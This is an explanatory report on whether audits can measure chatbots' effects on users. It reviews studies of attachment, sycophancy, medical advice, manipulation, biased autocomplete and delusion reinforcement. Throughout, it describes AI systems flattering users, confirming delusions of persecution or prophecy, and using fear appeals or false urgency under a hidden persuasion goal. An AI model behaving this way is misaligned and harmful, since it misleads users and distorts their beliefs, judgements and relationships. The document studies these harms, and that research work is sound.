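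Auditors can look for emergent harm by running longer conversations and judging each reply as before. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work that found models' expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship appear disproportionately in later turns. Compositional harm is harder to catch because the auditor needs a rule for judging the whole conversation. Even with a good rule, the auditor would not know whether the girl would have missed practice without the chatbot.

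### A month with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI have tried to measure such effects directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

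On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can still compare different ways of using ChatGPT. The table gives the regression coefficients for those comparisons, adjusted for starting scores and time spent chatting.

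| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open-ended topics | With longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | Higher |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Lower |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | Higher |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | Higher |

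The differences between groups are small. The last column shows that people who used ChatGPT for longer did worse on every measure, but the researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so those who chose to chat for longer may already have been struggling. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7.

Scoring a chatbot's replies can mislead an auditor about how its users fare. In the comparison between text and voice, people who used text reported slightly more loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who spent the same time with either the engaging or the neutral voice. An auditor who scored only the replies would have ranked text as the safest version. Automated classifiers rated 47 percent of its messages as empathetic, against 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. The text chatbot also reminded users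 of the value of human connection most often, and it ignored their boundaries in only 3 percent of messages, against 14 percent for the engaging voice.

This result needs some caution because voice users chose to talk for longer, and adjusting for time spent can create or hide a difference between the groups when the assigned version itself affects that time. Still, the trial doesn't support the idea that kinder replies mean healthier users. Intimate conversation also doesn't seem to be a reliable warning sign. Participants assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent, while among heavy users dependence was more strongly linked to non-personal topics, such as advice and explanations.

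The study could have missed effects for two reasons. Only 39 percent of the 2,539 people recruited completed it, so the results may not hold for the kind of person who drops out. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the baseline includes any attachment to the chatbot that people formed in the first few days.

### What the logs add

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than three million real ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, no person read them. A language model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. The team also surveyed voice users and received 4,076 replies.

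In a study of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, emotional use was rare and concentrated. For most signs of emotional use, most users showed the sign in almost none of their conversations, but a small number in the top tenth showed it in more than half. An auditor who sampled conversations at random could therefore correctly conclude that most people use ChatGPT as a tool, yet learn almost nothing about the people most likely to be attached to it.

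The classifiers have some validity. Among roughly 400 users with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often. But the classifiers detect words, so a lonely person who never mentions loneliness will not trigger them. They also flag a conversation if any one message qualifies, so long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

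Phang and colleagues tracked the heavy users for up to three months. Most changed little, while small groups showed more or fewer emotional signs over time. OpenAI did not have the information to explain these changes from the logs. For example, a person whose messages become more affectionate may be responding to the chatbot or may have just gone through a divorce.

### Sycophancy and quarrels

The best evidence that a particular kind of reply affects relationships concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models took the user's side. Some of the test cases were posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had condemned the poster's actions, the models endorsed them 51 percent of the time.

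The team then tested how such replies affect people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. People who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined dilemma. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

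Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but neither this nor a cold, machine-like tone significantly reduced the reply's effect on their judgement. An auditor who finds that a chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI and avoids gushing language therefore has little reason to think its users are protected from this effect.

The experiments measured intentions immediately after one exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person. The "dependence" in the title refers only to participants being 13 percent more likely to say they would use the sycophantic model again for similar questions, which might equally reflect satisfaction with it.

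*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the effects last. In the largest of its five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

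On the researchers' weekly measure, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.20). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and their inclination to seek it from friends and family by 0.37 points.

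Users of the sycophantic chatbot still spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, felt about as well understood by them, and showed no difference in emotional well-being. They also felt better after their conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends, since the drop in satisfaction was linked to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as humans did. That explanation fits the data, but it relies on a statistical analysis of two things the researchers measured but did not assign.

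Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, though the researchers preregistered it, and the result needs replication. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, which makes an effect easier to find. But the chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, and a product with memory might have stronger effects.

The two teams also chose different comparisons, which may affect the conclusion. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreement with neutrality, and found that one sycophantic conversation made people no more likely to blame the other person and no less able to take that person's perspective. Part of the effect in *Science* may therefore come from the critical model persuading people to abandon their position.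 The two sets of results do not strictly conflict, because the outcomes were not identical and Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. An auditor who reports that a chatbot makes users less willing to apologise must specify whether the comparison is with a neutral chatbot, a critical one, a talk with a friend, or no conversation.

### Companions and attachment

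Users of companion products such as Replika and Character.AI have more reason to form an attachment than users of a general assistant such as ChatGPT. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises interviews and surveys in which Replika users described friendship, emotional support and a sense of being understood. In one study that followed users over time, trust and self-disclosure deepened. Users see these as benefits, and an audit that counted only harms would leave them out.

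Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied how quickly such bonds form. They surveyed 303 users of the two products about their companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks, which 84 completed. In the second week, participants rated Study Bot differently from their own companion on most of 22 measures, including attachment. The two sets of ratings began to converge in the third week.

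The finding suggests that an auditor might not need a companion company's cooperation to study attachment, since a test chatbot can evoke some of the same responses in a month. It does not show that any chatbot can create a bond in anyone, because everyone in the study already had a companion, and their ratings of it predicted their ratings of Study Bot. The bot was also less neutral than Hwang and colleagues suggest, because its hidden instructions began by telling it that it was an AI companion. The ratings had not fully converged by the fourth week, when participants rated the intensity of their relationship with Study Bot 0.81 points lower on a seven-point scale than that with their own companion, and expected to miss Study Bot less if they lost access.

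Longer and better-controlled studies disagree about harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less interaction with people. A year is long enough to observe slow changes, but the study did not assign users to have a companion, and 63 percent did not return. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction works only if its assumptions about why they left are right.

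*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But the trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With about 90 people per group, it would have had only about a 27 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, the size found in the three-week trial of sycophancy.

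### Lonely people may seek out chatbots

The year-long survey and the small trial can both be accurate, because people who use companions differ from people who do not. Suppose 300 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely and the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If 60 percent of the lonely teenagers and 20 percent of the others use it every day, then 180 of its 320 daily users are lonely, or 56 percent. Among the 680 who do not use it daily, 120 are lonely, or 18 percent. An auditor with perfect data on all 1,000 would still find that daily users were about three times as likely to be lonely.

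An audit could just as easily mistake a helpful chatbot for a harmful one, because its users might still be lonelier than everyone else even if it relieved their loneliness a little. Following the same people over time helps, but people often start using a companion chatbot at a low point, and many would recover without it.

OpenAI's data seem to contain a real example of this kind of selection. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. The tasks differed too, so selection may not explain the whole reversal. Still, an auditor with only the logs would probably have concluded that voice makes people emotional, when it is at least as likely that people in an emotional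 mood prefer to talk.

Random assignment solves this problem, but only for whatever the researchers assign. They can easily assign a chatbot's tone of voice, but it is much harder to assign two hours of use a day, the exposure that worries people most. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) came closer by adjusting a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user to varying degrees, and following participants over 20 daily sessions. If an effect grows steadily as the model is made to seek a relationship more strongly, the chatbot's behaviour is a more credible cause.

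### Averages, time and the size of a trial

Relational effects also differ between users, so an average can hide them. In the ChatGPT trial, the tenth of participants who used it most became significantly more dependent on it and socialised significantly less. People who had used companion chatbots before, or who trusted ChatGPT more, also ended up more dependent on it. An auditor could study vulnerable users separately, as with rare output failures, but it is not yet clear which users are vulnerable. In the three-week trial, the effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI.

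Detecting a small average effect requires a large trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a trial needs about 390 people in each group. If a chatbot lowers satisfaction by a full standard deviation, but only for one user in ten, the average effect is 0.10 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 1,570 people in each group. An auditor with a smaller trial would probably report no significant effect, even though 10 percent of users had suffered a large one.

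All of these people have to take part for weeks, during which a company may update its product several times. The three-week sycophancy trial ran in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, by then more than a year old. The model's age matters little to scientists studying what flattery does to people, but an auditor reporting on this month's chatbot has evidence only from users of last month's version. Three weeks may also be too short, since nobody knows whether the small drop in satisfaction would grow, fade or stay the same over a year.

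### How much attachment is too much?

An auditor who ran a large, long and well-designed trial would still have no criterion for judging the results, because researchers do not agree on what to measure, let alone on a pass mark. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to return as a sign of dependence. Fang and colleagues used a scale that covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. Hwang and colleagues adapted questions from a Facebook addiction scale to ask whether people feel an urge to use their companion more and more. A chatbot could do badly on one of these measures and well on the others, so its maker and its critics could each cite the result they preferred, as Northpointe and ProPublica did over COMPAS.

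Some questions also mean something different when asked about a chatbot. To measure the intensity of a relationship, Hwang and colleagues borrowed from a scale for human partners and asked people whether their companion was irreplaceable. Agreement would be a good sign in a marriage, but with a chatbot it could mean that a company has made someone dependent on a product it may withdraw, or that a housebound widower has found something that helps him get through the evening. Whether a high score is good or bad may therefore depend on what else is in the person's life.

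How much dependence on a chatbot is acceptable is a question about values, which statistical significance cannot settle. After a week with ChatGPT, participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial scored an average of 1.45 on the five-point dependence scale. A large enough trial could show that a new version raises the average to 1.50, but not whether 1.50 is acceptable for adults or for 14-year-olds. The question needs an answer soon, at least in China, where new rules for emotionally interactive AI services address induced dependence and harm to users' real relationships, according to *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026).

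### Testing the chatbot's conduct instead

Studies of people are slow, so most tests in this area examine the chatbot's behavior, as sycophancy tests do. The classifiers that Phang and colleagues applied to ChatGPT's messages detect pet names and personal questions. Multi-turn tests with simulated users count how often the chatbot claims to have feelings. Simulated users have no friends, so tests that rely on them cannot measure whether real users lose touch with theirs.

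*HRGuard* shows how far such tests can go in dealing with compositional harm. Tan and colleagues wrote 1,000 conversations of five turns each. In half of them, the user wants help to manipulate another person, and the requests escalate gradually. In the other half, a possible victim asks for advice. A judge model gives each turn a risk score, and the system adds it to a running total after reducing the previous total by 15 percent. The system stops the conversation if one turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. If every turn scores 2, which is too low to stop the conversation by itself, the total rises from 2 to 3.7, then 5.1, then 6.4, and the system stops the conversation at the fourth turn.

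Without a filter, 46.9 percent of the conversations with DeepSeek-v4-flash, one of the models tested, ended in harmful help. Three general-purpose filters that judged turns one at a time reduced this to between 29.6 and 45.2 percent, and the running total reduced it to 3.3 percent. The comparison favors the new system because its designers built it around the same list of risks as the test and identified the manipulative users for it. But an auditor could apply the same idea to the invented 15-year-old by giving a small score to each reply that endorses withdrawing from other people, and flagging the conversation when the total gets too high.

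The auditor would still have to decide how many points each endorsement deserves, and only studies of people can justify the choice. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues propose that researchers first establish in experiments that a behaviour affects users, after which auditors can test for the behaviour alone as a proxy for the effect. Sycophancy is the best candidate so far, since experiments have linked it to what people intend to do about a quarrel. Empathetic language is a poor candidate because the most empathetic version of ChatGPT did not have the best outcomes.

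Auditors would need to validate even the sycophancy proxy again for the teenagers' chatbot. Participants averaged 38 years old in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and 40 in the ChatGPT trial. A 14-year-old who hears every evening that she was right may be more easily swayed than those participants, or may ignore it.

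## Can an audit measure how users understand what a system tells them?

Interpretive effects are changes in how a user understands an answer, themselves, other people or events as a result of using an AI system. For example, the invented 15-year-old whose friend Priya left her out of a group chat might misread a sound answer by treating a list of possible explanations as a firm conclusion. She might come to believe that Priya had been planning to exclude her for weeks. Or she might start to see herself as someone friends always drop, and reinterpret old memories to fit.

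An auditor would need different evidence to measure whether users understand advice, whether their beliefs change, and whether they come to see themselves differently. Experts can often settle whether someone has understood advice correctly. An experiment can show that a chatbot changed a belief, but not whether the new belief is an improvement. Changes in how people see themselves are the hardest to study, and most of the evidence about them comes from transcripts.

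### Sound advice that users misread or misuse

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten invented medical cases each, written as if the participant were the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever sources its members normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

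| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full text of the case | 94.9% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% with every model |
| Simulated patient, after a conversation with a model | 60.7% |

Some information never reached the model. In a random selection of 30 conversations, 16 users left out relevant details in their first message, and only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

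Participants also missed correct conditions that the models had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than someone choosing at random. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a chatbot. If a third of the people with a chatbot named one, about 47 percent of the control group would have done so.

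Choosing the right next step matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the results for that choice are less damning. The models alone chose the best course of action in 56.3 percent of cases, while participants who consulted them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group did about as well as those participants, so the chatbots did not help people decide, but there is no sign that they led people to worse decisions.

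An auditor who had replaced the participants with simulated patients would have reported a success rate of 61 percent instead of about a third. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions also had no relationship to the real participants' scores, so they could not show which cases people would find hard. Exam questions predicted users' performance poorly too. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, while participants using those models scored below 20 percent in the study.

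The participants were not ill, and they read their symptoms in a tidy description instead of having to notice them. The data come from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three models tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge could not close much of the gap, because the models could already identify a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. A model that asked better questions and explained which of its suggestions was most likely might close much more of it.

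The study's method suits auditors well. Doctors set the criterion in advance, the comparison was randomized, and the researchers collected the data in under eight weeks. They paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total.

### Attempts to manipulate, and their effects

Unlike medical cases, many of the questions people discuss with chatbots have no right answer. The EU's code of practice requires companies to examine harmful manipulation but lets them choose the method. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the details of its own method in March 2026 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The researchers measured manipulation attempts, which are a property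 of a model's replies, separately from effects on people.

In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. They marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and marked their position again. Then they could act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a fictional campaign group. Two thirds of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and the model had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. For half of these people, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, they gave it no techniques and instructed it not to deceive. The remaining third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

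An automated judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it did not. Both versions beat the cards at strengthening people's views and at getting them to agree to sign a petition, but the version with instructions to manipulate was not significantly more effective than the other.

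Participants whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who heard other groups maligned were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. But they are a good reason not to use the number of manipulative replies as a proxy for influence. Akbulut and colleagues want auditors to report both the number of manipulative replies and their influence, because they hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails.

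Results in one field did not reliably predict results in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences. The health cards were presented as reviews by other users and may have been more convincing than the cards on other topics. Results also varied by country, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

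The study is strong evidence that a model with a hidden goal can influence people, but it has two gaps that matter to an auditor. The model had such a goal in every conversation, so even the 8.8 percent is not an estimate of how often the ordinary product manipulates its users. Its measure of influence also counts any movement towards the model's position, whether the model persuaded the participant with a good argument or frightened them. Because the funds and supplements were fictitious and each involved a trade-off, the experiments could not show that anyone had chosen wrongly.

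### Opinions that shift while people write

A system can influence opinions without arguing for anything. In two experiments reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In a survey afterwards, participants' own attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence. The later version of the paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, also reports the shift in attitudes.

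*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen. When people write alone, they search their memory for ideas, but when an assistant keeps proposing text, they switch to judging and elaborating on its ideas. Its suggestions therefore largely determine which considerations come up.

An auditor cannot treat a user's acceptance of a draft as proof that the user believes it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions and an AI model turned those views into paragraphs. Participants were asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, usually only slightly. An auditor who has only the final text cannot tell whether most of the paragraphs were accurate or whether people accept anything that is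 close enough.

### Replies that reinforce delusions

In the summer of 2025, newspapers reported that some users had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people in that state. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, mania, psychosis or pseudoscience, and another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Testing each opening message on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in both the chat window and the API, produced 56 conversations. Two research assistants and a language model graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusional premise as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

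In the chat window, ChatGPT-4o scored three times as high as ChatGPT-5 for harmful behaviour, though ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic almost once per reply. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour as it did in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 scored somewhat better than it did there. Wang and colleagues later found, on a larger scale, that API and chat results also differ for other behaviours.

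Averages over a conversation also hid when each product referred the user to outside help. Both did so about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. This matters because a user whose delusion deepens over an evening needs the referral late, when ChatGPT-4o was less likely to give it.

The results did not stay valid for long. When the designer of the original benchmark tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, with the same 14 scenarios and model name, the ratio had reversed. An audit from August would have been badly wrong about the October model, and readers could not have told from the name that the model's behaviour had changed.

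The two human graders agreed only moderately about individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41), though the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used. A more basic limit is that "delusion reinforcement" grades the chatbot's reply, not its effect on a user. Confirming a delusion plausibly strengthens it, but the test cannot show this because Kimi K2, which played the patient, has no delusions. Kimi K2 could also be unconvincing in the role. In one conversation it wrote that it was calling a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then that it had reached the hospital. ChatGPT-5 went along with this, which is a real weakness in the chatbot, but few people would keep chatting throughout such an emergency.

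### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Anthropic has looked for similar effects among real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves the user holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acting against their values.

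To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user writing "you've opened my eyes" about a conspiracy theory, or "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted.

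| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

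In the conversations flagged for distorting beliefs, Claude endorsed what the user already suspected far more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. These suspicions were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or told users they really were prophets. Such responses affect how people understand themselves as well as the world.

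Sharma and colleagues think that their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who have been misled often don't know it or never come back to say so. That is likely, but the figures could also be too high. The classifier has only the user's version of events, so it cannot check whether, for example, a user's ex-husband really is following them. The user may also have held the belief long before the chat. And if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 percent.

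The published validation does not rule this out. More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. A classifier that rated every case "mild" would pass unless more than 5 percent of the cases were severe. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also warns that, without careful validation, estimates of people's states of mind based on what they type are only weak approximations that hold in one context. It adds that a single gloomy message means much less than a trend over several months, which an analysis of separate conversations cannot detect. It still calls for researchers to develop better measures based on conversations, with psychologists' established questionnaires as a starting point. Some of these questionnaires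 cover personal values and sense of purpose, which comes close to measuring how people understand themselves. A randomised trial that repeated them over several months could show that a chatbot changes users' scores, but it would be less clear what the change meant, because people whose standards have shifted may rate their lives differently even if their lives have not changed.

### Cha's three presuppositions

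Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that the problem begins with auditors' assumptions about harm, before they measure anything. In Cha's view, many audits assume that people can specify harm outside real interaction, that members of a group experience it in the same way, and that it does not change over time. These assumptions become less plausible when a chatbot adapts to each user, because two people may receive different answers.

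The medical study supports part of the objection to specifying harm in advance, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. But the doctors had decided what counted as a mistake before anyone took part, and their standard worked well. Auditors may therefore be able to define a harm in advance, even if they need real interaction to find out how often it occurs.

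Cha illustrates that groups are not uniform by describing two users from the same demographic group who read the same reply. The reply contains no overt stereotypes, and a conventional audit would pass it. One user finds it harmful and the other does not, because they have had different experiences. Another aspect of a user's identity, such as a low income, can add a kind of harm that others in the group would not feel. Cha concentrates on replies whose framing or assumptions are open to interpretation, and deliberately leaves out slurs and explicit stereotypes, on which people broadly agree.

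Suppose a chatbot for teenagers tells two girls from immigrant families that they are allowed to set boundaries with their parents. One is relieved that somebody has finally said so. The other thinks the chatbot has mistaken her family's closeness for control. An audit that compared replies to immigrant and non-immigrant teenagers would find no difference if everyone got the same sentence. Asking a panel of immigrant teenagers would help, but a majority vote would treat the more common reading as the whole group's. The auditor could accurately report that 60 percent welcomed the reply and 40 percent resented it, but those figures would not settle whether the reply should pass.

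To illustrate change over time, Cha describes a user who at first enjoys food recommendations tailored to their culture but, after learning more about stereotyping, finds the same recommendations reductive. A survey in the first month would record satisfaction, and one in the twelfth would record harm. Auditors can deal with this by surveying users again, but they also need to set their criterion in advance, because a company cannot comply with a standard that each user may revise after the fact. Cha acknowledges that disagreement and change make clean measurement and accountability difficult.

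A product could learn what each user finds harmful, which would leave less for an auditor to do. Cha objects that most of the work would fall on people whom the default settings serve badly. They would have to put up with more bad replies, correct them more often, and disclose more about themselves to get the treatment that others receive automatically.

### Changes that users welcome or do not notice

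Cha limits the argument to "experiential" harms, which users can identify themselves and say made them feel bad. The argument is persuasive for these harms, since nobody is better placed than the second girl to say that a reply felt alienating. But an audit that relied on such reports would miss any change that users don't notice or that they welcome.

Research has found both kinds. Most of the people whose opinions shifted while they wrote were unaware of the influence. The Transmitter reports that participants in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the models that flattered them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

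The clearest evidence comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got better ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. People who choose to rate a conversation are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Even so, the man who regretted sending a message Claude had written for him would probably have used a complaints button, while the one who thanked Claude for confirming that his neighbours were spies probably would not.

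### Hard to measure, or disputed in value?

Auditors could consider interpretive effects too subjective to audit for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Some effects are hard to measure, and better studies can help with those. Others would remain contentious even if auditors measured them perfectly, because people disagree about whether those effects are bad.

| Effect on the user | Why it is hard to measure | What people could still dispute |
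|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands medical advice | Simulated users are a poor substitute for people | Little, if doctors agree on the right answer |
| Comes to believe that a neighbour is a spy | A transcript contains only the user's account | Little, if someone can check the facts |
| Changes position on the death penalty | The user may not notice, so the auditor needs a comparison group | Whether the new position is better |
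| Feels alienated by an ambiguous reply | Readings differ, change over time and often go unreported | Whether the reply was at fault |
| Sees a marriage or their own character differently | The change may take months, with no record of the earlier view | Whether the user has gained insight or lost it |

When a question has a factual answer, auditors can meet the objection that their measures are subjective by scoring users' beliefs and decisions as right or wrong, without asking how anyone feels about them. Staying at home with bleeding around the brain is a mistake, whatever group the user belongs to and however much they liked the chatbot. The same approach works for questions about tax, the law or the safety of a vaccine. It also catches errors that users don't notice or mind, which self-reports cannot do. Auditors could also ask users how sure they are. If people who say they are 90 percent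 sure are right only 60 percent of the time, the chatbot may be making them overconfident, and a control group would show whether it is.

Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, agree that evaluators can rely more on accuracy where a clear external standard exists, but they are more concerned with situations that lack one. In one of their examples, a user assumes that someone in a conflict acted out of malice. One system accepts the assumption and recommends a confrontation, while another acknowledges the user's feelings, keeps several explanations open and leaves the decision to the user. The researchers suggest that experts or AI judges could rate replies for these qualities before release, and that studies of users could check the ratings afterwards.

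They present no data, so we do not yet know whether higher ratings would mean better judgement among users. Their standard also favours reflection and independence, which is reasonable but not neutral. Someone in an abusive relationship may be better served by a chatbot that plainly calls it abuse than by one that keeps several explanations open.

Many real conversations mix questions of fact with questions of value, and an auditor can sometimes separate them. If the 15-year-old comes to believe that Priya excluded her on purpose, a study that recruited pairs of friends could ask Priya. Priya might not answer honestly, but her answer would be better evidence than a transcript that gives only one side. The study could not score whether the girl should go to Priya's birthday anyway.

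## What would auditing effects on users require, and should auditors do it?

A study that included Priya's account would require two families' consent and months of work, and the auditor would learn about only one friendship. To judge the chatbot, the auditor needs evidence about thousands of users, and six kinds of study can provide some of it.

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness | Cost and access |
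|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial before release | That a version or behaviour caused an average change | People drop out, and few trials last more than weeks | High; the auditor must be able to vary the product |
| Panel of users who donate chats and answer surveys | How the same people change over months or years | Other events in their lives may explain the change | Moderate; needs users' consent but not the company's |
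| Analysis of company logs | How often rare signs appear in ordinary use | The logs contain only what people type | Low per conversation; needs the company's data |
| Simulated users | How the chatbot behaves in many situations, including dangerous ones | Simulators behave differently from people | Lowest; needs only the API or chat window |
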